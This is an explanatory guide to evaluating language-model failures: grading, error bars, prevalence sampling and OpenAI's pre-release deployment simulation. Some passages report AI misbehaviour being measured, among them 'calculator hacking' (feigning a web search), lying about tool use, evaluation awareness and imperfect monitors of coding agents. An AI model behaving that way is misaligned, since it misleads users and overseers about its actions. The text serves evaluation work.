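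Researchers who train models from scratch can also test a model's design. Choshen and Abend suspected that some designs work best when words come in a similar order in both languages. They took 18-word German sentences, scrambled the words of every sentence in the same way and trained translation models on the result. An older recurrent network, which reads words one after another, lost 2.65 BLEU points. A Transformer, the design behind today's language models, lost nothing when it learned its own codes for word positions. Both models used the same sentences, so the difference came from the design.

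#### When a product has several parts

Teams that build on another company's language model usually can't do any of this. Most of the practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had trouble turning test results into fixes, because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the retrieval system or the model. The researchers call this the results-actionability gap. To deal with it, one interviewee listed what must not happen, derived requirements from the list and linked every test to a requirement, so that a failed test showed which function had broken.

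Swapping one part at a time is another way to locate the fault. Suppose the invented team tries a rented model that receives a prompt and a few similar past translations, and it gets 12 of 100 large numbers wrong. The number of errors falls to 11 when the team removes the suspect instruction, to 10 when it uses another model, and to 3 when it checks and corrects the past translations. This suggests that the fault lies in the retrieved translations. Correcting them is a better test than removing them, because removal would also shorten the input and take away guidance on style.

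#### Testing many explanations

The more explanations a team tests, the more likely a wrong one is to pass by chance. If 20 wrong explanations each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

*EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system in which AI agents examine a model's successes and failures and propose one to three explanations. Before testing an explanation, the system fixes the claim, the cases it applies to, the expected direction and minimum size of the effect, and the statistical test. The result can be "supported", "refuted" or "inconclusive".

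When the system tests several explanations or signals, it uses a standard correction such as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. This limits the expected share of false findings among those accepted. It ranks the p-values, which measure how surprising each result would be if there were no effect, from smallest to largest. It then compares each with its rank divided by the number of tests, multiplied by the tolerated share of false findings. With five invented explanations and a tolerance of 5%, the calculation looks like this:

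| Explanation | p-value | Limit | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands comma | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Invoice layout | 0.015 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Several numbers in one sentence | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Currency | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| Position | 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

The team accepts the last explanation in the ranking that meets its limit, along with every explanation above it. Without the correction, the team would also have accepted currency, because its p-value of 0.045 is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

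In one case study, the system took 26 measurements of how a small model read charts. It selected nine for testing, and only one remained statistically significant after the correction.

In these experiments, Liu and colleagues tested the explanations on the same cases that had suggested them, because they had found that separate sets contained too few examples of each failure to support many explanations. Even with the correction, a chance pattern in those cases could pass the test, so "supported" is weaker evidence than it would be on new cases. The researchers did test the repairs on separate cases.

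Liu and colleagues report that one of those repairs worked without a confirmed mechanism. On a test of audio understanding, the system rejected one explanation for the failure and left two inconclusive, but making the model check its answer before committing to it still raised accuracy from 43.0% to 60.2%. Similarly, if the invented team told its model to check every number and the errors stopped, that would not show what had caused them, because the instruction might make up for a gap in the training data, a misleading cue or a bad past translation.

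## Scoring the set and deciding whether the failure is systematic

The invented team's counts of wrong translations are only as accurate as the grader, which can be a rule, a person or another model. Husain and Shankar recommend a rule wherever an objective test exists, and a model where grading takes judgement. A rule can settle most number errors, but the team's rule wrongly accepts *2 billones* for "2 billion" and rejects *doce* for 12, so someone who reads Spanish has to check its results. With 40 or even 200 short sentences, that person may as well grade them all. A team that suspected its model of being rude to customers would have no such rule, and with thousands of cases it would probably need a model to grade them.

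### When people disagree

Suppose two people grade the same 200 translations. Both fail the same 8, both pass the same 184, and each fails 4 that the other passes. They agree on 96% of the translations, but on only half of the 16 that at least one of them failed. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for the agreement that would arise by chance. Each person failed 6% of the translations, so if both had handed out their verdicts at random, they would have agreed 88.7% of the time (0.06² + 0.94²):

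> kappa = (0.960 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.65

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and a widely used scale counts 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial". The eight disputed translations are more useful than the score. Some disagreements may be slips, such as a digit one grader overlooked. Others may reveal a gap in the pass criterion. It requires every number to appear in the translation, so a translation that turns room 12 at 1,250 dollars into room 1,250 at 12 dollars would still meet it. If there is such a gap, the team should fix the wording and regrade.

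Some cases have no answer that people can agree on. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used test sets for suspicious labels and showed each suspicious case to five workers. They estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in these sets were wrong. In ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, 2,916 of 50,000 labels failed the check, and for 598 of those no answer won a majority. It is safer to leave such cases out of the failure rate and report how many there were.

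### Checking a model grader against people

A model grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures it catches, and its specificity is the share of good outputs it passes. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the rate it reports is:

> observed rate = 0.90 × true rate + 0.05 × (1 − true rate)

Even a flawless translation model would appear to fail 5% of the time. Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders:

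> true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

After correction, an observed failure rate of 20% becomes 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 17.6%. An observed rate of 6% becomes 0.01 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.2%, which is four fifths lower than the observed rate.

The team has to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity from cases that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the grader caught 36 of 40 known failures and passed 95 of 100 known good translations, then flagged 12 of 200 new translations. The method of Lee and colleagues gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 8% for the true failure rate, so the team could not tell whether the model had failed at all. (A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time.)

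The correction also assumes that the grader errs equally often on every kind of case. This assumption failed in OpenAI's hate test, which counted permitted translations of hateful text as failures. A correction worked out on a mixture of conversations would not have removed that fault, because it came from one kind of request. OpenAI found it by investigating a bad score, and might have missed a fault that improved the score. Graders also miss less obvious failures more often. OpenAI's monitor for misbehaving coding agents caught 97.6% of clear cases at the intended severity level, but only 69% of borderline ones.

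A grader can also be better at judging one model's outputs than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect grader. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. Because the correction divides by this quantity, any error in estimating it has a larger effect when the value is low. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models made the better one look clearly worse. A team that changes its model should therefore check the grader again on the new model's outputs.

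A model grader can have high agreement with people and still create a false difference between groups. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), a panel of six models scored 860 student essays on four topics. The panel's kappa against human raters was 0.66, but its scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), while the human scores did not (p = 0.47). The panel had been slightly generous on one topic and slightly harsh on another. Similarly, a grader that tended to misread long numbers could produce the gap between large and small numbers that the invented team was looking for.

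Arawjo's remedy is prediction-powered inference, which adjusts the grader's overall result by its average error on a random sample that people have also graded. Suppose the grader marks 20% of 1,000 translations as failures. On a random 100 of these, it marks 21 as failures and a person marks 18, so the corrected rate is 20% − 3% = 17%. Arawjo advises collecting at least 30 human labels in each group being compared, and using only other cases to refine the grader's instructions. The Rogan–Gladen correction does not need a random sample, so a team can add known failures to the labelled cases. This helps when failures are rare, since 100 random translations may contain only one or two.

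For a small challenge set, it may not be worth making either correction. Lee and colleagues compared using human labels to correct a model grader with using the same number of labels to measure the rate directly. By their formula, correcting a grader that is right 95% of the time on both passes and failures gives a more precise estimate than direct labelling only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%, even with unlimited cases to grade. On votes from Chatbot Arena, none of the seven graders they tested beat direct human labelling.

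### Error bars for small sets

Suppose a person grades 40 new sentences with large amounts of money, drawn at random from the invented log, and fails 12 of the translations. The failure rate is 30%, but another 40 sentences would probably give a different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, shows how different. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of cases and z as 1.96 for a 95% interval, it is:

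> [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)
>
> = (0.348 ± 0.150) ÷ 1.096, or about 18% to 45%

A result with no failures is also uncertain. A model that fails 5.8% of the time will get through 50 sentences without a failure about once in 20 attempts, so no failures in 50 is still consistent with a true failure rate of about 6%. The Wilson interval puts the upper limit slightly higher, at 7%. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a test of advice from chatbots, found no failures in 65 responses and reports that the true rate could be as high as 5.6%.

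Researchers have debated how to calculate such intervals for language models. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) urged developers to treat test questions as a sample from a larger population and to report the uncertainty of every score. Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples approximately follow a bell curve. The interval for a failure rate is then p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n).

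Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, objected that Miller's approach fails for small sets. If a model passes every case, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the result were certain. In simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson intervals or Bayesian ones, which start from a range of plausible rates and update it with the results. They accept Miller's approach for tests with thousands of questions, but most challenge sets are small.

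Arawjo's simulations, with 15 to 100 cases, also favoured Wilson intervals for a single failure rate. Like Bowyer and colleagues, Arawjo warns against the bootstrap, a popular method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing cases from the sample. The two papers differ on how to compare two models on the same questions. Arawjo found a simpler formula more reliable in the worst case than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues.

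*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The interval of 18% to 45% describes logged sentences with large amounts of money, not all requests. If the team had written the sentences itself, the interval would not describe any clear population.

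### Comparing with a control group

A 30% failure rate on large amounts doesn't show that size matters, because the model might fail just as often on small ones. The team draws 40 sentences with small amounts from the same log, has the same person grade them and finds 3 failures. The Wilson interval for this control group is 3% to 20%, which slightly overlaps the 18% to 45% for large amounts. The true rates can differ even when the intervals overlap, so the team should test the difference directly.

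If size were irrelevant and the 15 failures fell at random among the 80 sentences, a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 3, in either direction, would occur about 2% of the time, so Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02. This is fairly good evidence of a difference, but the gap could be anywhere from about 5 to 39 percentage points. Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test too cautious for small samples. If all failure rates are treated as equally likely beforehand, their Bayesian method gives a 99.5% probability that the model fails more often on large amounts.

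Matched cases need a different test. Suppose the team had made each small-amount sentence by editing a large-amount one. In 27 pairs both translations pass, in 2 both fail, in 10 only the large amount fails and in 1 only the small amount fails. Pairs with the same result on both sides provide no evidence about the effect of size, so the test uses only the other 11, which split 10 to 1. If size were irrelevant, either amount would be equally likely to be the one that fails in each of those pairs, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. This is McNemar's test, and Arawjo recommends a slightly less cautious version.

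#### Many suspicions

A p-value of 0.02 is weaker evidence if the team has tested ten suspicions and this was the best result. Under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the limit for the smallest of ten p-values is 0.005, so the result would count as significant only if several of the others were also low. The team could instead take the most promising suspicion and test it alone on new sentences.

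Corrections of this kind make small sets much less informative. Arawjo tried eight prompts for a model that sorts customer-support messages, which makes 28 comparisons between pairs of prompts. With 20 messages, picking the highest-scoring prompt would choose an inferior one 43% of the time. After correction, 20 messages were enough to rule out the worst prompt in only 3% of samples, while 80 were enough in 97%.

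#### Near-copies

All these calculations assume that each case provides separate evidence. Suppose the 40 large-amount sentences are ten standard invoice sentences, each in four versions, and the four versions always pass or fail together. The team then has 3 failures in 10 rather than 12 in 40. The interval widens to between 11% and 60%, and the p-value against the same control group rises from 0.02 to 0.09.

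The effect varies widely in real tests. Miller adjusted for related questions on three public benchmarks and found that the true uncertainty was 1.1, 1.9 and 3.0 times the unadjusted figure. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), repeated trials shared a prompt, and adjusting for this made the intervals a median of 4.1 times wider. Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's adjustment is unreliable in small samples, so the simplest approach for a small set is to keep one case from each group of near-copies.

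### Running each case more than once

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same sentence can pass on one run and fail on the next. Suppose the team runs its 40 large-amount sentences five times each and counts 60 failures in 200 runs. If 12 sentences failed every time and the other 28 never did, something about those 12 causes the error. If every sentence failed once or twice, any large amount is at risk. The overall failure rate is 30% in both cases, so the team should record results for each sentence.

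Treating the 200 runs as 200 separate cases would shrink the interval to between 24% and 37%. In the first situation that would be wrong, because the extra runs added no information about other sentences. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the effect of repeated runs with 16 models on 99 programming problems, run five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. Pooling the runs made intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. For the typical model, even unlimited repetition would narrow a correct interval by only 14%. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest two or three runs per problem in a pilot, then using the rest of the budget for more problems.

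Repetition is more useful for comparing two models on the same cases. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half the problems, their scores must differ by about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant when the analysis ignores that both answered the same problems. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Hard problems tend to be hard for both models, so much of the variation between problems cancels out in the comparison, and the randomness of single runs becomes the main source of noise.

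Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how freely a model departs from its most likely next word, because this changes the behaviour under test. A model that mistranslates a sentence 30% of the time at its normal setting might always translate it correctly at temperature zero, and the team would miss an error that users see.

### Failures that disappear on a rerun

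Suppose a model has a random 30% chance of failing any prompt each time it is run. A team runs 200 prompts once, keeps the 60 that the model fails as its challenge set, and rewrites the model's instructions. On the next run, the model fails 18 of the 60. This matches its original 30% failure rate, so the rewrite may have done nothing, even though the failure rate on the set appears to have fallen from 100% to 30%.

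Statisticians call this regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. According to *Regression to the mean* (2005), an introduction for epidemiologists, the effect is more noticeable when measurements are noisier and when researchers remeasure only subjects with an extreme first result. A set of prompts kept because they failed once meets both conditions. If the model failed the same 60 prompts every time, the rerun would show no drop.

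The effect can also make a harmless change look damaging. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) re-examines a benchmark of "skills", which are packages of instructions for AI agents. In cases where agents had succeeded at least 80% of the time without a skill, adding one seemed to lower their success rate by 20.8 percentage points. On runs not used to select those cases, the drop was 0.1 points. Choosing the best of several options can similarly inflate a measured gain, as it did in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), where a program repeatedly kept the best of four rewritten prompts.

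To avoid the trap, the team should ignore the run it used to choose the cases. It can run the old and new versions again on the 60 prompts, several times each, and compare those results. If the old version now fails 30% of the time as well, the rewrite has not helped. Even with fresh runs, the set is still unfair to the model whose failures were used to build it. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) found that, on questions a group of models had helped to select, the systems that fell relative to others were descendants of those models.

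### Isolated, systematic or undecided

Before grading, the team should decide what failure rate would matter. Suppose it chooses 5% for large amounts. It draws sentences at random without looking at the translations, keeps one from each group of near-copies and has a person confirm the verdicts. It then applies this rule:

- The failure is systematic if the whole 95% interval for large amounts lies above 5%. The suspected trigger also has support if the rate is significantly higher than in the control group, after correction for any other suspicions tested.
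- The failure is isolated if the whole interval lies below 5%.
- Otherwise, the question is undecided.

Four invented results show how the rule works:

| Failures, large amounts | 95% interval | Failures, small amounts | p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 40 | 18% to 45% | 3 of 40 | 0.02 | Systematic, and size or the comma probably matters |
| 12 of 40 | 18% to 45% | 11 of 40 | 1.00 | Systematic, but with no sign that size or the comma matters |
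| 4 of 40 | 4% to 23% | 1 of 40 | 0.36 | Undecided |
| 0 of 80 | 0% to 4.6% | 0 of 80 | 1.00 | Isolated |

The 5% limit is a choice, and a team that translates medical doses would set it far lower. At a limit of 1%, the team would need 381 sentences with no failures to call the problem isolated.

When a result is undecided, the team needs to test more sentences. In the third row, the model failed four times as often on large amounts as on small ones, but on so few sentences that chance could easily explain the difference. If the true rates were 10% and 2.5%, the team would need about 190 sentences in each group to have an 80% chance of getting a p-value below 0.05.

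## Estimating how often users meet the failure

The hypothetical team found 10 failures in its 200 sentences with large numbers. This 5% rate cannot be applied to all requests, because most of the million requests in the month's log contain no number at all. To estimate prevalence, the share of all requests in which the failure occurs, the team has to know how many logged requests each sentence represents.

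The number of requests that each of these 200 cases represents is known. The search matched 12,000 requests and 300 of them were drawn at random, so each drawn request represents 40. The price-list line kept in place of 60 near-copies represents 2,400. If that line passed, the ten failures represent 400 requests, or 0.04% of the month's total. If it failed and its near-copies failed too, the ten failures represent 2,760 requests, most of them from one shop.

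No such calculation works for the 40 sentences from customer complaints, because nobody knows how likely an error is to prompt a complaint, and so how many errors each complaint represents. Sentences that a linguist or a language model wrote have no known link to the log either.

### Weighting the samples

The 400 errors involve only numbers with a thousands comma. To count number errors of every kind, the team can return to the two random samples it read when it checked its unit test, one of the flagged translations and one of the rest:

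| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Translations in the log | 2,000 | 78,000 |
| Translations read | 100 | 400 |
| Each one read stands for | 20 | 195 |
| Errors found | 40 | 2 |
| Estimated errors in the log | 800 | 390 |

That makes about 1,190 errors a month, or 1.5% of the 80,000 requests with numbers and 0.12% of all requests. Pooling the two samples without weights would give 42 errors in 500 translations, or 8.4%, which is too high because the team read flagged translations at almost ten times the rate of the others.

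In this method, called stratified sampling, the team divides the log into groups, or strata, draws at random within each and weights each group's result by its size. Wei, Zufall and Jia propose it in *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* for social media companies, which an EU law requires to report the accuracy of their automated moderation. To estimate what share of forbidden posts a filter catches, a company must estimate how many the filter missed among millions of visible posts. In their method, a classifier sorts those posts into strata by how likely they are to break the rules, and people then label a random sample from each stratum. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but cannot bias it, because people make the final judgement. In a simulation with 1.7 million online comments, the best version needed about half as many labels as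 simple random sampling.

#### Where the next labels should go

The number of missed errors could be anywhere from about 50 to 1,400, so the monthly total could be anywhere from about 850 to 2,200, even if the count of 800 flagged errors were exact. That count is also uncertain, but much less so, with a range of about 620 to 1,000.

The standard error of the total, which measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the truth, is about 290 errors. Reading another 400 flagged translations would reduce it only to about 280, while reading another 400 unflagged ones would reduce it to about 220. The next labels therefore belong in the unflagged group. In general, the most efficient plan gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is its error rate:

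> Flagged: 2,000 × √(0.40 × 0.60) ≈ 980
>
> Not flagged: 78,000 × √(0.005 × 0.995) ≈ 5,500

By this rule, about 85% of the labels should come from the unflagged group. Since nobody knows the error rates in advance, Wei and colleagues estimate them from a small pilot sample in each stratum. They add one imaginary error and one imaginary pass to each pilot, so a stratum whose pilot contained no errors still gets some labels.

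The team could also split the unflagged group, for example by putting sentences that contain "billion" in a separate stratum with its own random sample and weight.

#### A different chance for every item

Some companies go further and give every item its own chance of selection. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content violating its policies. An item's chance of entering the daily sample is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from an automatic classifier. The estimate then divides by that chance:

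> prevalence ≈ sum of (views ÷ chance) over the violating items drawn ÷ sum of (views ÷ chance) over all items drawn

If the risk score makes an item ten times as likely to enter the sample, the item counts a tenth as much in the estimate. The score therefore affects the estimate's precision but does not bias it. Over a year of daily use, the share of violations in samples drawn this way was 6 to 11 times the share in samples based on views alone.

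Relying too heavily on the classifier's score when selecting the sample makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, selecting by the fourth power of the score made the confidence interval almost three times as wide as selecting by the score itself. With the fourth power, a violation that the classifier rated harmless has a tiny chance of being selected, and if it is selected, it outweighs the rest of the sample.

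Pinterest uses a language model to label the items, and at low prevalence the model's false alarms matter more than the violations it misses. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the violations it reports are false. Missing a tenth of the real violations would lower the estimate by only a tenth. The invented team would face the same problem if it used a model to grade a random sample of all requests, since 0.12% of them contain a number error.

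### Requests affected and users affected

The share of users who meet an error depends on how the errors are spread among them, so it can differ from the 0.12% of requests that contain one. Suppose the invented service has 50,000 users a month. If each of the 1,190 errors reached a different person, 2.4% of users would be affected. If all the errors were in the price lists of 25 shops, the share would be 0.05%. Heavy users run a greater risk. Someone who sends 20 sentences with numbers in a month, each with an independent 1.5% chance of an error, has a 26% chance of getting at least one.

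In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, but that 0.07% of users active in a given week send such messages. These figures show the gap between per-message and per-user rates, though they describe users' messages rather than model failures.

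To measure the share of users affected, a team has to sample users and look at what each one received. Dobi and colleagues call this share "user reach" and leave a full treatment to future work. Measuring user reach takes more reading than sampling requests, because a team that reads only some of a user's translations may miss the one that was wrong. Neither user reach nor the share of requests affected reflects severity, so a wrong page number counts as much as a wrong invoice total.

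### Hard cases and ordinary traffic

The GPT-5.5 system card reports that 0.822 of responses to OpenAI's set of hard harassment cases were acceptable, so 17.8% were not. But OpenAI estimates that about 0.056% of conversation turns in ordinary use, or one in 1,800, would violate the harassment policy.

The first rate is more than 300 times the second, but both could be right because they have different denominators. The first is per hard conversation, and OpenAI chose those conversations because earlier models had handled them badly. The second is per turn in a sample meant to resemble recent traffic, including requests for recipes and spreadsheet formulas, which are unlikely to lead the model to produce harassment. The second rate also doesn't account for the separate safeguards around the model, so OpenAI expects users to see fewer violations than it implies.

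The lower figure also depends on how OpenAI measures it. In July 2026, OpenAI forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with the equivalent of 56 in the GPT-5.5 card. Most of the drop probably came from an update to the measurement procedure, because OpenAI found no significant change in harassment when it ran both models through the updated version.

### Forecasting prevalence before release

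OpenAI made both forecasts with Deployment Simulation, a method it described in detail in June 2026. A new model has no usage log to sample from, so the method borrows the log of its predecessor. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
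2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour, old or new, and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It included only de-identified conversations from users who had agreed to this use, and excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and API requests. Graders based on GPT-5 checked the conversations for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hate, inventing facts and lying about tool use.

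The researchers publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance. After the release, they revised these forecasts using a more realistic simulation, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of failure rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a failure that occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Some errors were far larger. The worst for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2.

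Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's hard cases, for the nine kinds of forbidden content that both methods cover:

| | Simulation | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the direction of large changes (at least 1.5-fold) | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Predicted the direction of all changes | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |
| Came closer to the real rate for GPT-5.4 | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

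The two methods disagreed on five of the 13 large changes, and the simulation was right each time. Three of the five concerned extremism, where all the models had perfect scores on the hard cases. Those scores could not show a change in either direction, and the researchers counted them as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right on 9 of 10 large changes and the hard cases on 7. Part of the simulation's lead therefore comes from the extremism cases having become too easy. A developer also can't know before a release which changes will be large, so 74% is closer to the accuracy it can expect.

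For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming that each category's rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories. These included 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but only 3 of the other 9. However, a forecast of no change can never show a developer that a failure is about to become more common.

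To find out where the errors came from, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The users' messages were the same kind as in real use, so any difference from the real rate must come from the simulation. Simulation error accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. By July, OpenAI had reduced the median simulation error to a factor of 1.2.

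Revising the forecasts before the GPT-5.4 outcomes came in did not make all of them more accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) had forecast about 47 harassment violations per 100,000 responses. The revision lowered that forecast to 36.5, but the actual rate was 63.4.

Models also rarely recognise replayed conversations as tests. This is an advantage over artificial tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations.

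#### What the simulation can miss

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, much as Pinterest does with its risk scores. OpenAI still relies on deliberate attacks and targeted tests for the rarest failures.

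The automatic search for new kinds of misbehaviour has had only one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that a simulation would have revealed it before release. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so this result is weak evidence about whether the search would catch something rarer.

The method also assumes that people will ask the new model for the same things as the old one. A new feature or a news event can change what people ask for, and so can a more capable model if people start to trust it with harder tasks. The simulation covers only one response per conversation, so it does not capture how users react to the new model's answers, though in early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

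A translation service is an easier case, because one request usually doesn't depend on another. The invented team could run a new model on 2,000 requests that contain numbers, chosen at random from last month's log. If the new model were no better than the old one, it would make about 30 errors.

#### Simulating an agent's tools

Agent sessions are harder to replay because agents act on things outside the conversation, such as files and websites, which may have changed since. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

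Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to a coding agent running on GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 as the new model. The simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services. They then showed another model a real and a simulated run side by side and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean that it could not tell the two apart.

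When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. This is better evidence than the side-by-side test, because a tool response can look plausible and still be wrong. But the tasks came only from cases where OpenAI had a full record of the code, and the study does not compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what the agents did later. OpenAI has continued to use the approach, and reported in September that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

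#### Testing the method on public conversations

OpenAI evaluated its own method on its own models, using logs that outsiders cannot see. The public registration made it harder to pick favourable results afterwards, and the researchers disclosed two mistakes that made their method look worse once corrected. But an accurate forecast does not prove that the rate is right, because the same graders produced both the forecast and the figure it was checked against. If a grader missed half of all harassment both times, the two figures would match and both would be half the true rate.

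OpenAI also could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with real use, because it had changed its procedure too much since making them. That comparison is supposed to check whether the method's forecasts are accurate.

Outsiders can try the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent logs. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50%.

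*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes several limitations of the public data. Most of the conversations are brief, and in 3% of them the user only greets the model. Prediction errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, as for the others. Sample size also limits which failures can be found, since a failure must occur in about three of every 100,000 responses to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations.

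Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often an OpenAI model found something wrong with their responses to 10,000 WildChat prompts. The ranking closely matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in artificial conversations, for the 11 models that appeared in both. The judge may have favoured OpenAI's models, although using a different OpenAI judge barely changed the order. The matching order doesn't show how often the models fail in use, which only the other companies could check against their own logs.

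## Choosing what to fix and checking the fix

Few teams can repair every failure they confirm. To decide the order, a team can weigh how often a failure occurs, how much harm each occurrence does to the user (its severity) and how much the repair would cost. Suppose the invented translation team has confirmed three failures and scores their severity on a scale where 1 is a blemish that most readers would ignore:

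| Failure | Cases a month | Severity | Total harm | Days to repair | Harm prevented per day of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing "¿" | 9,000 | 1 | 9,000 | 3 | 3,000 |
| Changed number with a thousands comma | 400 | 100 | 40,000 | 5 | 8,000 |
| "Not" dropped from a safety instruction | 30 | 2,000 | 60,000 | 10 | 6,000 |

The dropped "not" does the most harm in total, but fixing the number error prevents the most harm per hour of work because it takes half as long as fixing the dropped "not". The missing question mark ranks last on both measures, even though it is 300 times as common as the dropped "not".

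More data would make some of these figures more precise. The estimate of 400 number errors is based on 10 failures in 200 sentences, so the true figure could be from about 220 to 720. If it is 220, fixing the number error would prevent only 4,400 units of harm per day of work, and fixing the dropped "not" would rank higher.

Severity scores are value judgements, so no amount of data would settle them. Someone has to decide that one dropped "not" is as bad as 2,000 missing question marks, and a team that chose 4,000 would fix the dropped "not" first. Multiplying severity by frequency is also a value judgement, because it treats a slight annoyance to 2,000 people as equal to a serious injury to one, which many people would reject.

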